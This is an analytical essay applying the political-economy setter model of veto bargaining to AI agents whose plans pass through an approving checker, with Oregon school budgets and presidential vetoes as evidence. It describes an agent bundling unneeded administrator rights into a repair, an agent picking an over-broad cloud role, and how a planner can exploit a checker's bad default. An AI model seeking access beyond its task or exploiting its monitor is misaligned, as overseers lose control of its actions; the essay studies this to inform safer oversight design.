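# The default after a veto in AI designs, and the bargaining power it gives the planner

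## Designs in which one part proposes and another can only refuse

An AI agent is a model that acts through software, for example by running commands, editing files and changing settings. Many developers divide such an agent into two parts. The first chooses an action or a whole plan, and the second, which may be another model, a fixed program or a person, approves or vetoes that choice before anything runs. The system also needs a rule for what happens after a veto. It might stop, let the first part try again, or let somebody else act instead. Political economists have studied the same arrangement in legislatures and local budget votes since the 1970s, and AI designers can use most of their theory.

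### A repair with something extra in it

Suppose an agent looks after a company's web service, which slows down and starts to drop requests. The agent's planner reads the logs and proposes correcting a faulty setting, restarting the service, and giving the agent's own account permanent administrator rights over the neighbouring databases. The first two steps fix the fault, while the third only makes the agent's later work easier. A checker can only approve or reject the whole package.

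Microsoft sells an agent of roughly this kind for its Azure cloud. In Microsoft's example, an alert arrives at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds memory use at 94% and climbing, sees no recent change to the software, and recalls that a restart solved a similar problem before. It recommends another restart and shows two buttons, Approve and Deny. There is also a precedent for the over-wide request. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a case inside the company. An agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control of the whole cloud account, and an automated check caught the mismatch. The agent was probably not bargaining. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes comparable incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent is trying to help and goes further than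 the user would allow. Whatever the agent's motive, the example requires only that a proposal can combine a useful repair with an unnecessary grant of access.

The *planner* is the part that chooses which action or plan to propose. The *veto holder*, here the checker, can approve or reject that plan but cannot write one. Because the checker must accept or refuse the repair as a whole, the planner has made a *take-it-or-leave-it offer*. The *concession* is how much the plan contains of what the planner wants and the veto holder does not. Here it is the administrator rights. An hour's access to one database would be a small concession, and permanent control of every database would be a large one. The *default* is what happens if the veto holder rejects the offer. Political economists call it the reversion point or the status quo.

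"Wants" is shorthand for a ranking. Training or instructions lead the planner to pick plans with more access over plans with less. The argument does not depend on whether it has desires in any richer sense. The checker also ranks outcomes, putting a working service above a broken one and treating unneeded access as a drawback.

### What a rejection selects

A checker that vetoes a proposal is choosing between two outcomes: the one the proposal would bring about and the one that follows a rejection, which somebody also chose. If the checker refuses a repair and the system then does nothing, the service goes on dropping requests until morning, so the checker has picked a night of failures over the repair. That may well be right, but a refusal isn't automatically the cautious answer, because its merit depends on both outcomes.

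*VReAct* (2026), a pilot study of an agent with built-in verification steps, includes a configuration in which a judge reviewed the planner's plans before the agent could use them. The judge rejected all five, and the system then ran the question as a single task with no plan, so each rejection was in effect a decision to work without one. Across all configurations, runs without a plan reached the right answer twelve times out of fifteen, and runs that executed a plan did so once out of twelve. The configurations also differed in other ways, so the gap does not cleanly measure the benefit of the fallback. Still, the judge's refusals did no harm largely because the system worked reasonably well without a plan.

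Older defences of the veto often assume that the default is acceptable. In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that the American president should have a veto over legislation. He expected the objection that a power to stop bad laws can also stop good ones, and replied that an institution which keeps things "in the same state" is much more likely to do good than harm. He thought constant changes in the law were the greater evil. When a president's veto stands, the old law remains in force, so Hamilton's argument holds where people can live with the old law, but it does not apply to a web service that is already failing.

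Forty years earlier Montesquieu, in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, a book of *The Spirit of the Laws*, approved of a power to reject legislation but thought the veto of the Roman tribunes faulty because it could also halt the executive. He blamed that veto for "infinite mischief" and wrote that executive business consists mostly of momentary operations. An earlier law stays in place when a new one is vetoed, but blocking an operation may leave nothing in place when somebody needs it. Most of what AI agents propose looks more like operations than like laws.

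Designers of AI systems have three broad kinds of default to choose from.

*Halting* means the system does nothing further or moves to a fixed safe state. In the review mode of Microsoft's agent, pressing Deny stops the proposed restart, and the slow service stays slow unless someone fixes it another way.

*Resampling* means that the system asks the planner for another proposal. The planner might propose the same repair with narrower rights, or the same rights with a better explanation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a checking layer, JevAct, that discards a flagged proposal and has the model propose again with feedback, up to a fixed number of revisions.

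*Deferral* means that a person or a more trusted, usually less capable, model chooses the action. In the repair case, the system might wake the engineer on call or hand the fault to an older model that can do little more than perform a restart.

Working products combine these defaults. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sends any action that would cross the edge of its sandbox (the restricted area in which it may act freely) to a separate reviewing model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. The reviewing model reviewed 720 of them and denied seven. After four of those denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. As a further default, three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, abort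 the agent's current turn, according to OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*.

A developer can also change the default without changing the veto. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which a classifier, a model that labels each action as allowed or blocked, stands in for the user. When Anthropic first described this mode, a blocked agent looked for a safer path, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session the system stopped and turned to the user. In unattended runs, where there was no user, it terminated the process. By late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation gave the same two thresholds, but an unattended run that reached one of them no longer ended. The blocked action did not run, but the agent kept working, which left the planner free to go on proposing actions.

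### Why designers separate proposing from approving

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler makes the most general case that generating plans and deciding on them can be separate tasks. Language models suggested this to him, because they produce many varied outputs on request and people normally discard most of them. Discussions of dangerous AI had long assumed what he calls a unitary agent, a single system that holds the goals, forms the plans and carries them out. Such a system's plans may be unreadable, and in effect secret.

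In an open agency, generative models draft a range of proposals, a range of critics helps to select among them, and other agents carry out the selected plan in small steps, under budgets and schedules. Independent monitoring guides revisions along the way. One advantage of this design is that components other than the planner must be able to interpret the plan as a set of actions, which gives people some chance of reading it too. Drexler regards a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection.

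The model describes roles, and Drexler says explicitly that it does not specify which systems fill them. One very capable AI system could fill every role. His later *Role Architectures* lists the roles as proposing, evaluating, selecting, enacting and updating plans, and it leaves the choice of plan to people, supported by AI evaluation. It also recommends that little depend on any single proposal, so that AI systems that usually do roughly what people want, but occasionally make a serious mistake, can still do important work.

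The engineers at OpenAI have a more practical reason for separating the reviewer from the main agent. The main agent is trained to complete the user's task, and Trębacz and colleagues point out that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. A reviewer in a separate model call only has to decide whether one action should run. Developers can test and improve that decision without retraining the main agent.

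The checker need not be cleverer than the planner. When critics objected that a single president was unlikely to be wiser than a whole legislature, Hamilton replied that the veto is justified because the legislature can make mistakes, even if the president has no superior wisdom. Much the same argument supports using a weak but trusted model to check a strong one, as long as the weak model can understand what it is reading.

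A commenter on Drexler's essay raised a difficulty that separation does not remove. They argued that even if every component is mostly aligned (mostly does what people intend), the system as a whole still contains strong pressure towards things like a larger budget. The part that drafts the proposals can easily write such things into them. The administrator rights in the repair are an example, and a separate checker approves them even though they are in plain view.

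### Vetoing, choosing, amending and proposing

A veto is the least power the deciding side can hold, and the open agency model gives that side more. Montesquieu distinguished the power of *resolving*, which is the right to ordain something on one's own authority or to amend what others have ordained, from the power of *rejecting*, which is the right to annul someone else's resolution. In his view, approval was no extra power, since it only declares that the holder does not intend to reject.

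A checker with only a veto must accept or reject the whole repair, including both the restart and the administrator rights. A checker that can *choose* picks from several repairs, which helps if they differ in the access they grant but not if all of them include the administrator rights. A checker that can *amend* can remove the rights and approve the restart. A checker that can *propose* can write its own repair, but this requires much of the planner's skill, and many designs use a separate planner because the checker lacks that skill.

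Some AI systems contain a pure veto. The agent in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) has a critic that reviews each proposed action. The critic writes a short critique and then a verdict, which must be exactly APPROVE or REJECT. A reviewer that gives reasons still has only a veto. OpenAI's reviewer returns a rationale with each denial, which the planner can use to see what to avoid, but the planner still writes the next proposal.

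Other systems look like vetoes but give the deciding side more power than that. When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can approve it, send it back with instructions, or amend it freely in a text editor. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of ordinary requests for permission, and takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. Users may also reject plans more readily because they lose little by doing so, since the agent simply goes on planning. Hamilton similarly thought a president would use a qualified veto, which Congress could override by two thirds of each house, more readily than an absolute one.

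The way a system packages its requests also affects what a person can refuse. Microsoft gives its agent two separate buttons, "Grant permissions" and "Approve action". The first appears when the agent's own account lacks the access that an action needs, and the access it gives is temporary. A person can therefore refuse the extra rights and still approve a restart, provided that the restart does not depend on them. Having a separate veto over each item comes close to having a power to amend. The repair in the running example cannot be split this way, so a person must accept or refuse the restart and the administrator rights together.

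### The question about the planner's power

Suppose the checker's only power is a veto. It correctly assesses the repair and predicts what will happen if it refuses, and it never approves anything worse than the default. How much can the planner get from it?

The checker's rule is strict for some purposes, but it compares the planner's offer only with what would happen if the checker refused. The planner could have written a repair without the administrator rights, but the rule does not compare the offer with that repair, and a checker that can only refuse cannot propose it.

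In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analyzed a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and found that a worse default lets the proposer ask for more. Their analysis is known as the setter model, after the agenda setter who makes the offer. Its exact results depend on strong assumptions. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. An AI system may fit that structure better than a legislature does in some respects and worse in others.

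## The setter model: how a worse default lets the proposer ask for more

Economists in the 1970s usually explained a town's spending by its median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ordered by how much they want the town to spend. The amount this voter prefers can beat any other in a majority vote, so it should win if candidates compete freely for votes. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that many budgets start as a single proposal from a school board or public agency, which voters can only accept or refuse. By a count they cite, twenty-two American states required local votes on school taxes and budgets. The median voter in such a town can't hold out for a preferred amount, because only the board or agency may put it on the ballot.

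### A setter who wants the largest budget

The agenda setter in their model wants the budget to be as large as possible. They took this assumption from William Niskanen's work on bureaucracy and thought it suited a school superintendent particularly well. Voters have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each voter has a favourite level of spending and likes a budget less the further it lies above or below that level. The setter knows these preferences. The law fixes the default, perhaps at zero or last year's spending, and the setter cannot change it. Each voter votes yes if the proposal is at least as good as the default, so the setter looks for the largest budget that at least half the voters will vote for.

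Proposition 1 compares two defaults, one of which every voter finds at least as good as the other and at least one voter finds strictly better. The setter gets at least as large a budget under the worse default. Anyone who would accept a given budget over the better default would also accept it over the worse one, so every budget that could pass under the better default can still pass under the worse one, and some larger ones may pass too. The result depends only on how good the voters think the defaults are, not on how much money each contains.

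Voters often disagree about which default is worse. Someone who wants low taxes may prefer a default of zero to one of half last year's budget, while a parent with children at the school prefers the reverse. Even so, by Proposition 2, lowering the default never lowers the budget that passes, provided that the town would raise the money in the same way under the default as under the proposal, and that both defaults lie below the median voter's favourite amount. Suppose a voter prefers a budget of 120 to a default of 80. Since this voter's preferences have a single peak, the peak must lie above 80. A default of 60 would therefore be even worse for this voter, who would still accept 120, so the setter loses no votes when the default falls. If the default is already at or above the median voter's favourite amount, no larger budget can win a majority, and the setter can do no better than keep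 the default.

Suppose the decisive voter (the one whose vote completes the majority) wants the town to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. This voter will accept up to 120 if the default is 80, and up to 200, twice their preferred amount, if the default is zero. Romer and Rosenthal write that "the worse the status quo, the greater this threat".

This led them to what they called a seemingly perverse conclusion, that most voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without asking than if voters must approve every dollar. With that tax in place, a refusal leaves the schools with a modest budget instead of nothing, so the setter can't use the prospect of no budget to get a large one through. The developer of an AI agent could apply the same idea by having the system do a plain restart whenever the checker rejects a more ambitious repair.

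### The old bridge and the zero-base budget

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the theory with a highway department that proposes to replace a bridge. Building the new bridge means destroying the old one, and a special tax pays for the work. A community of three voters must approve the plan. If the old bridge is in good condition, the voters approve only a modest replacement, or none. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can spend on the new one.

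In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the state of the old bridge affects whether a replacement is worth building, because the community loses the old one. Once a replacement is worth building, its best size does not depend on the old bridge, but when the department controls the agenda, the size does depend on it. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can get approval for a new one so expensive that all three voters would rather spend less. They vote for it because the ballot does not offer a cheaper bridge.

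The example also shows that the median voter is not always decisive. As the old bridge improves, the voter whose approval limits the department changes several times. A system with a single checker avoids this complication, so in this respect it fits the theory better than an electorate does.

They then applied the theory, more speculatively, to *zero-base budgeting*, a reform that the US Congress was considering. Legislators would review an agency's programmes from zero instead of taking its existing budget for granted. A 1976 bill proposed doing this at least every five years to get rid of programmes that had outlived their use. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that the reform could strengthen the agencies whose work most legislators wanted to keep. If refusing an agency's request leaves it with no money, a legislator who values the agency will accept a good deal of padding. An agency that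 controls its own proposals may therefore prefer a low default. They thought the danger was greatest where overworked committees had little time to examine requests, and concluded that a default above zero would often control spending better. Oregon later raised its default for school budgets to at least the previous year's spending, and Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the setter's ability to use the default as a threat.

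An AI system that does nothing without the checker's approval is structured much like a zero-base budget. If doing nothing is very bad, the checker is in the same position as the legislator who cannot let the agency close, even though the design looks strict because the planner must justify everything it does.

### One veto holder on a line

The theory is simpler with one veto holder instead of an electorate. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) describes a version in which Congress proposes laws and the president can veto them. If we ignore Congress's power to override a veto, the model works as follows.

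Every possible outcome is a point on a line. The planner's favourite point is p and the veto holder's is v, with v below p. Each loses one unit of value for every unit of distance between the outcome and their favourite point. The default is q. In the repair example, the line could measure how much access the agent has to the company's systems. The checker thinks v is the right amount. Below v the agent has too little access to do its job properly, and above v it has more than it should.

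The veto holder accepts any point that is at least as close to v as the default is. These points run from q to its mirror image on the other side of v, which is 2v − q. The planner proposes whichever of them lies nearest to p. The outcome is therefore:

- p, if q is below 2v − p;
- 2v − q, if q lies between 2v − p and v;
- q, if q lies between v and p;
- p, if q is above p.

With v = 0 and p = 10, five different defaults give these results:

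| Default (q) | What the veto holder accepts | Outcome | Veto holder's loss under the default | Veto holder's loss under the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 to 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −8 | −8 to 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| −12 | −12 to 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | −3 to 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | −12 to 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

A default of −4 gives the agent 4 units less access than the checker wants. The planner proposes 4 units more than the checker wants, and the checker accepts, though it is no better off than under the default. If the default is −8, the planner can get 8 units more. At −12, the checker would accept anything up to 12, but the planner wants only 10 and proposes that. The checker ends up two units better off than under the default, though it could not have insisted on this gain. Romer and Rosenthal made the same adjustment for a setter who prefers a particular budget to the largest one.

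A default of 3 produces deadlock. It gives the agent somewhat more access than the checker likes but less than the planner wants, so any change that one of them would welcome makes the other worse off. The checker would propose going back to 0 but can't make proposals. With a default of 12, the agent has more access than even the planner wants, so the planner proposes a reduction to 10 and the checker agrees.

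All four cases follow from one rule. The outcome lies on the planner's side of v, as far from v as the default is, unless the planner's favourite point is closer to v, in which case the outcome is that point. A default of −3 is therefore as bad for the veto holder as a default of 3.

*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2019) varies the veto holder's favourite point instead of the default, which it fixes at 0, with the proposer's favourite point at 1. If the veto holder's favourite point is below 0, the default stands. If it is between 0 and a half, the proposer offers twice that amount, and if it is above a half, the proposer offers 1. The paper's summary, that the proposer extracts all the surplus, is slightly too strong. A veto holder whose favourite point is 0.8 strictly prefers 1 to the default of 0, and so keeps some of the surplus, for the same reason that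 the checker gained two units in the table.

In this model the veto holder never uses the veto, because the planner knows what the veto holder will accept and has no reason to propose anything else. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the number of vetoes doesn't show how much power the veto confers. In the example, the planner would take 10 without a checker but takes 4 with a checker and a default of −4, so the veto moves the outcome by six units without a single rejection. For the same reason, we can't tell from the low rate of denials at OpenAI alone whether the reviewing model restrains the main agent a great deal or hardly at all.

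### The largest concession

For AI systems it is often more convenient to measure the concession directly. Let B be the value to the veto holder of a plan that contains no concession, such as a repair with no extra access. Let e be the size of the concession and c the cost of each unit of it to the veto holder. A plan is then worth B − c·e. The default is worth r. The veto holder approves the plan if

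B − c·e ≥ r,

and rearranging this gives

e ≤ (B − r)/c.

The right-hand side is the planner's *leverage*, the largest concession it can obtain given the default. If the planner wants only a limited amount, w, it asks for no more than that. When r is below B, the concession in the approved plan, e*, is therefore the smaller of w and (B − r)/c. When r is at least B, the concession is zero, because the default is at least as good as the best plan the planner can offer.

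In the running example, the checker values a clean repair at B = 100, and each unit of unnecessary access reduces that value by c = 10. The example assumes for now that the planner wants more access than it can get. If a rejection leaves the service failing all night and corrupts some orders, an outcome worth r = −20, the planner can obtain (100 + 20)/10 = 12 units of access. If a rejection puts up a holding page, worth 0, it can obtain 10 units. If a rejection leads to a restart by an older, trusted model, worth 70, it can obtain 3. These values have no natural unit, and adding the same number to B and r changes nothing because only the gap between them matters.

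This is the same rule as on the line, with the concession measured as distance from v. If B is 0, c is 1, w is 10, and the default's value is minus its distance from v, the rule reproduces every outcome in the table.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) uses an example with almost the same form. A policy x is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, who holds the veto, and the default is worth 0 to both. The largest concession would be 2, which would leave the responder with nothing. But the proposer must choose from a limited set of randomly drawn workable policies, and the best acceptable one usually falls some way short of 2. With eight policies to choose from, a proposer who offers only policies that benefit both sides gets 1.47 on average and leaves the responder 0.53. A longer list would bring the proposer closer to 2. By the same reasoning, a planner that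 can draft many variants of a repair can get closer to its full leverage than one that can think of only a few, given the same checker and default.

Substituting e* = (B − r)/c into the value of the plan gives B − (B − r) = r. So unless the planner wants a smaller concession, the veto holder ends up with exactly what the default would have given it. With r at 0, the checker approves a package that fixes the service, a gain of 100, and grants ten units of access, a loss of 100, so the checker is no better off than if it had refused.

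Some improvements to the system therefore don't help the checker. If a better planner writes repairs worth 150 instead of 100, it can ask for 15 units of access instead of 10. If engineers instead isolate the databases so that each unit of access does half as much harm, the planner can ask for 20 units. In both cases the checker still ends up with 0. But raising the value of the default by 10 makes the checker 10 better off. Of B, c and r, only r affects what the checker ends up with.

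That changes once the planner has as much as it wants. Suppose the planner has no use for more than 8 units of access. With r at 0, it asks for 8, though it could have had 10, and the checker keeps 20. A repair worth 150 would now leave the checker with 70, because the planner wouldn't respond to the gain by asking for more access.

The concession is proportional to the gap B − r, but only between two limits. If the default falls in value from 70 to 40, the gap doubles from 30 to 60, and the concession doubles from 3 to 6. For the planner that wants at most 8 units, the relation holds for defaults worth between 20 and 100. Above 100 the concession is zero, and below 20 it stays at 8. A developer who improved the default from −20 to 10 would see no change in what this planner asks for, and might wrongly conclude that the default does not matter. Improving it from 20 to 70 would cut the concession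 from 8 to 3.

### Why no scheming is needed

Many kinds of planner would behave as the model predicts, not only a devious one that works out how desperate the checker is and exploits it. Romer and Rosenthal noted that a superintendent may sincerely believe that the schools deserve more money. That superintendent would ask for as much as the voters will approve, and so would one who merely enjoyed running a large department.

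The general argument needs only a process that picks the highest-scoring plan the checker will approve, and a score that rises with the concession. Suppose the checker approves plans that ask for up to 10 units of access. If the process has settled on a plan with 6 units, it hasn't found its best plan, because a similar plan with 7 would also be approved and would score higher. The same is true at 7, 8 and 9, so the process ends up at 10. The process might be careful reasoning about the checker, but it might equally be a training method that rewards completed tasks, where extra access happens to make tasks easier to complete. Plans that ask for 11 units are rejected and get no reward, while plans that ask for 10 get slightly more reward than plans that ask for 9, so training shifts the planner toward 10. This can happen without any part of the system representing the checker, as an opponent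 or otherwise.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem using a similar argument. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, a robot's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could give up a little more of an omitted attribute to gain more of something its objective counts. A veto limits this sacrifice. The planner's objective omits the checker's interests, but they fall only to r instead of to the lowest possible level. Adding the missing attributes to the objective may not prevent bad outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes conditions under which an objective can cover everything people care about and still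 be a catastrophic substitute for their values.

A result from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, is closer to the case of a planner and a checker. Engineers sometimes train a robot behind a *safety filter*, a separate program that steps in when an action would lead to danger. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if the filter prevents every safety violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible, the learner converges on the best behaviour that the safety limits allow, even if it has no information about the filter. This is useful to roboticists because the filter need not reduce performance in the long run. But it also means that if the filter permits something rewarding that its designers would rather not allow, such a learner will eventually find it.

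What a proposer learns to offer depends on how the other side decides what to accept. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) reports a simulation of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Ten simulated proposers each made up to 10,000 offers, keeping track of which amounts had paid best. The simulated responder would turn down money to avoid unequal shares. The proposers had no concern for fairness, but they eventually settled on offering half because the responder's behaviour made that the most profitable offer. A checker that is willing to refuse greedy packages, even when refusing leaves it worse off, can likewise end up with more than r.

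The argument also assumes the checker's rule stays fixed while the planner adapts to it. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, published in 2026, covers simulations in which two players take turns in the two roles and both learn from their payoffs.

According to that review, play ends up fairer than in older models where players copy whoever is doing better. If developers keep retraining a checker in response to what planners ask for, the limit itself may change.

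Leverage limits how much the planner can get, but a planner may ask for less. A planner with no use for extra access has a w of zero and proposes the clean repair however bad the default is. Whether a given AI agent asks for as much as it can get is an empirical question that these proofs and simulations do not settle. They do show that an agent could do so without bad intentions.

### What the model takes for granted

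According to Rosenthal, predicting the result of a vote under agenda control requires specifying the preferences on both sides, the rules of the procedure, whether the voters look ahead, and who knows what. The formula for e* relies on a few strong assumptions to specify all four.

Romer and Rosenthal soon relaxed the model's assumptions. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) starts with a setter who knows exactly how the vote will go, then adds uncertain turnout and a series of votes. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) restates the theory. With full information, the setter picks the budget that leaves the decisive voter indifferent, so proposals should pass with just over half the vote. When turnout is random, a setter who wants the highest expected budget may aim for a different share of the vote. If the law allows several attempts, the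 setter plans to propose successively smaller budgets, starting high in the hope that many supporters of spending turn out. This assumes that voters treat each vote as the last and do not hold out for a better offer.

Uncertainty also weakens the central prediction. Once the default is high enough to keep the schools open, raising it further could lead to either smaller or larger proposals under the 1979 theory. This is plausibly because a better default makes voters harder to please but also makes defeat less harmful to the setter, who can then take more risk. A planner that is unsure what its checker will approve may face the same two pressures.

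Five assumptions matter most for AI systems, and later sections relax each of them.

- There is one proposer. If the veto holder or other parts of the system could make offers too, they would bargain over the gap between B and r, and the planner would not automatically get all of it. The section on subagents that each hold a veto takes up this case.

- There is one offer. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by the political scientist David Primo that further rounds make no difference if both sides know each other's preferences and the default stays in force until they agree. The section on rejections that bring another proposal asks what happens when those conditions fail.

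- The planner knows what the veto holder will accept, and the veto holder understands the plan. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, dropped both the single offer and the known preferences. Depending on which equilibrium the players reach, the veto holder's private information can wipe out most of the proposer's power or leave it almost intact. The section on veto holders that cannot judge the proposal, and planners that cannot predict the veto, covers mistakes on both sides.

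- The default is fixed. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, studied a setter who makes a series of proposals to a group of voters, where each approved policy becomes the next default. Under a condition on preferences that many realistic settings meet, the setter ends up with its favourite outcome whatever the original default was. A single checker has more protection than a group, because it can keep the original default by refusing everything. But this protection fails if the planner can make the default worse by other means, which is the subject of the section on planners that can change the default.

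- The veto holder accepts when it is indifferent. Romer and Rosenthal called this choice arbitrary and unimportant, and within the model they were right, since a planner facing a checker that refuses ties can ask for 9.99 units instead of 10. It matters much more if veto holders also refuse offers that are clearly, but only slightly, better than the default. The next section, on budgets and laboratory games, looks at whether people do.

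## What budgets and laboratory games show about the model

To test whether a worse default leads to larger proposals, researchers need a default that neither the proposer nor current voters chose. Otherwise, a town might have a low default because its residents dislike public spending, and that dislike would also affect its budgets. Oregon's school districts came close to meeting this condition because a formula based on 1916 spending set their defaults.

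### Oregon's school budgets

An Oregon school district could collect tax up to a limit without asking its voters. Romer and Rosenthal give the formula for that limit, slightly simplified, as BASE × 1.06^(t − 1916), where t is the current year and BASE depends on what the district spent in 1916. By 1971, each dollar of base let a district collect nearly $25. Many districts had no base and could collect nothing without a vote. A school board that wanted more than the limit had to hold a vote, and if the voters refused, the district got only the formula amount.

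A superintendent in 1971 could not change what the district had spent in 1916. If boards gave the median voter the spending they wanted, two districts with similar residents would spend the same, whatever their bases. Under the setter model, the district with the smaller base should spend more.

However, the bases were not assigned at random. A rural district that later filled up with young families would have both a low default per student and many voters who cared about schools. Researchers could adjust for such differences only as far as their data allowed.

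Romer and Rosenthal published their first test in 1982, along with a companion study with Radu Filimon. Ladha and colleagues report that both studies found the usual median-voter equation predicted spending significantly better once it included the default. Ladha and colleagues then studied 111 districts that held budget elections for the 1971–72 school year, adjusting for family income, the cost of school spending to the typical household, and the number of students per family. They estimated that a district could not run its schools if its default was below $211 per student. Districts just below this threshold proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it.

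The theory predicts this effect, but it is much smaller than the doubling in the earlier example, which assumed that voters dislike overspending and underspending equally. Parents who would hate the schools to shut might accept more than double, while other voters might accept much less.

Above the threshold, however, a default 10% higher went with proposals about 1.8% larger. By that estimate, a district with a default of roughly $430 per student would propose as much as one whose schools could not open at all. Romer and Rosenthal's theory with uncertain turnout allows proposals to rise with the default. The pattern may also mean that districts with large bases had voters who liked spending, and that the adjustments missed this. The Oregon evidence supports the claim that a disastrous default helps the proposer, but it does not show that every improvement in the default reduces what the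 proposer asks for.

The study also found that voters seemed almost unaware of state aid. Their votes fitted a model in which they overlooked about 97% of it. The aid raised proposed spending by roughly 30%, about twice the effect of being below the threshold, so part of the setters' power came from the voters' ignorance. State aid averaged $229 per student, and nearly every district would have been above the threshold if voters had counted it. Voters were reacting to a default that they believed was worse than it really was. A planner could exploit a checker in the same way if the checker believed that a refusal would leave the service down all night, when in fact an engineer was on call.

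A setter with full information would never lose a vote, but 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. The average vote in favour on the first ballot was 53.5%, close to the bare majority the theory predicts, so a small mistake could lose the vote. In an average district, asking for $50 too much per student would have cut the vote in favour from 53.5% to 44.6%.

Defeated boards seldom cut their budgets by much. Sixteen of the 42 resubmitted the same budget, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. All 42 eventually passed a budget, four of them on the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that turnout explains some of this. They cite Daniel Rubinfeld's survey of a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, mainly because more women with school-age children voted the second time. People with the most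 to lose from a closure may have been more likely to vote as it drew nearer.

### When the schools did close

Some districts closed their schools when voters did not approve taxes. In Estacada, voters turned down four tax proposals in a year and then a fifth in November 1981, by 1,784 votes to 1,635. The superintendent closed the schools that Friday until further notice (Education Week, 1981). Lincoln County's schools shut for two weeks in September 1983, until voters passed a levy (Education Week, *States News Roundup*, 1983). *Time* correspondent William Marmon visited Eagle Point, a town of 2,600 people whose voters had refused budgets of nearly $5 million five times.

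Such closures were rare. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* counted nine between 1976 and 1987, in a state with about 300 districts. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of those districts had no tax base and had to ask voters for money every year. If a similar number had no tax base in the earlier period, fewer than one in a hundred of their yearly budgets ended in a closure. The setter model predicts that closures will be rare, but only a model that allows for mistakes or angry voters can explain why any happened. The closures also showed voters elsewhere in Oregon that the threat was real.

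In May 1987 Oregon's voters approved the "safety net," which raised the default to the last approved level of spending. Corcoran and colleagues found that this weakened the setters' threat. The reform is in some ways a better test than a comparison between districts, because it changed the default but not the setters' right to propose. But it changed the default across the whole state at once, so anything else that changed in Oregon in those years could have affected the results.

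By late September, 37 of the state's 304 districts, with about 15% of its public-school students, were running on the safety net. Many voters had evidently used their new freedom to say no. Hillsboro cut 50 teachers and all school sports after its voters refused a $2.5 million levy. LaGrande dropped after-school activities, and its students walked out. Critics called the reform a "safety noose". The new default was still poor for voters who cared about music or sport, but much better than closed schools.

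The Christian Science Monitor also reported that the Gresham and Oregon City districts suffered more when voters refused an increase, because the year before they had drawn on other funds and asked for smaller levies. A default that copies the last approved amount penalizes a proposer who once asked for less. Similarly, if an AI system's default after a veto is to keep whatever access the checker last approved, a planner that proposes a temporary reduction is worse off if the checker later refuses an increase.

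Later studies found that setters differed in how far they used their power. *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) studied Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. It concluded that large districts used low defaults, and the closures these implied, to obtain more than the median voter wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found a similar split among 544 New York districts in 1975–76. The large ones behaved more like budget maximizers, while proposals in the small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted. Superintendents of small districts may be more likely to meet voters in daily life. Voters in large districts may also have different tastes or know less about the budget.

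### Why a veto helped presidents cut spending but not raise it

The American federal budget allows a different test, in which Congress proposes and the president can veto. If they cannot agree on an agency's funding before the fiscal year starts, the law technically cuts off that funding. In practice, Congress passes a temporary measure, which by long custom funds the agency at last year's rate, or at a lower rate if a pending bill contains one. The default is therefore usually below what Congress wants.

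Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, worked out what this means for the veto. Suppose the default is 100 and Congress wants 130. If the president wants 110 and dislikes errors in either direction equally, he will accept at most 120, and Congress has to come down to that. If he wants 150, he will sign a bill for 130, because a veto would leave the agency with only 100. Congress can ignore his wish for more. (The example leaves out Congress's power to override a veto, which limits how far the first president can pull spending down.)

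To test this, they collected presidents' requests and final appropriations for 43 agencies from fiscal 1948 to 1979, a total of 1,230 cases. They measured both figures relative to the agency's previous appropriation. When the president wanted less than Congress, the estimated effect of his request on the final figure was 1.01, so a request 10% higher went with an appropriation about 10% higher. When he wanted more than Congress, the estimate was 0.461, so a request 10% higher went with an appropriation only about 4.5% higher. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level.

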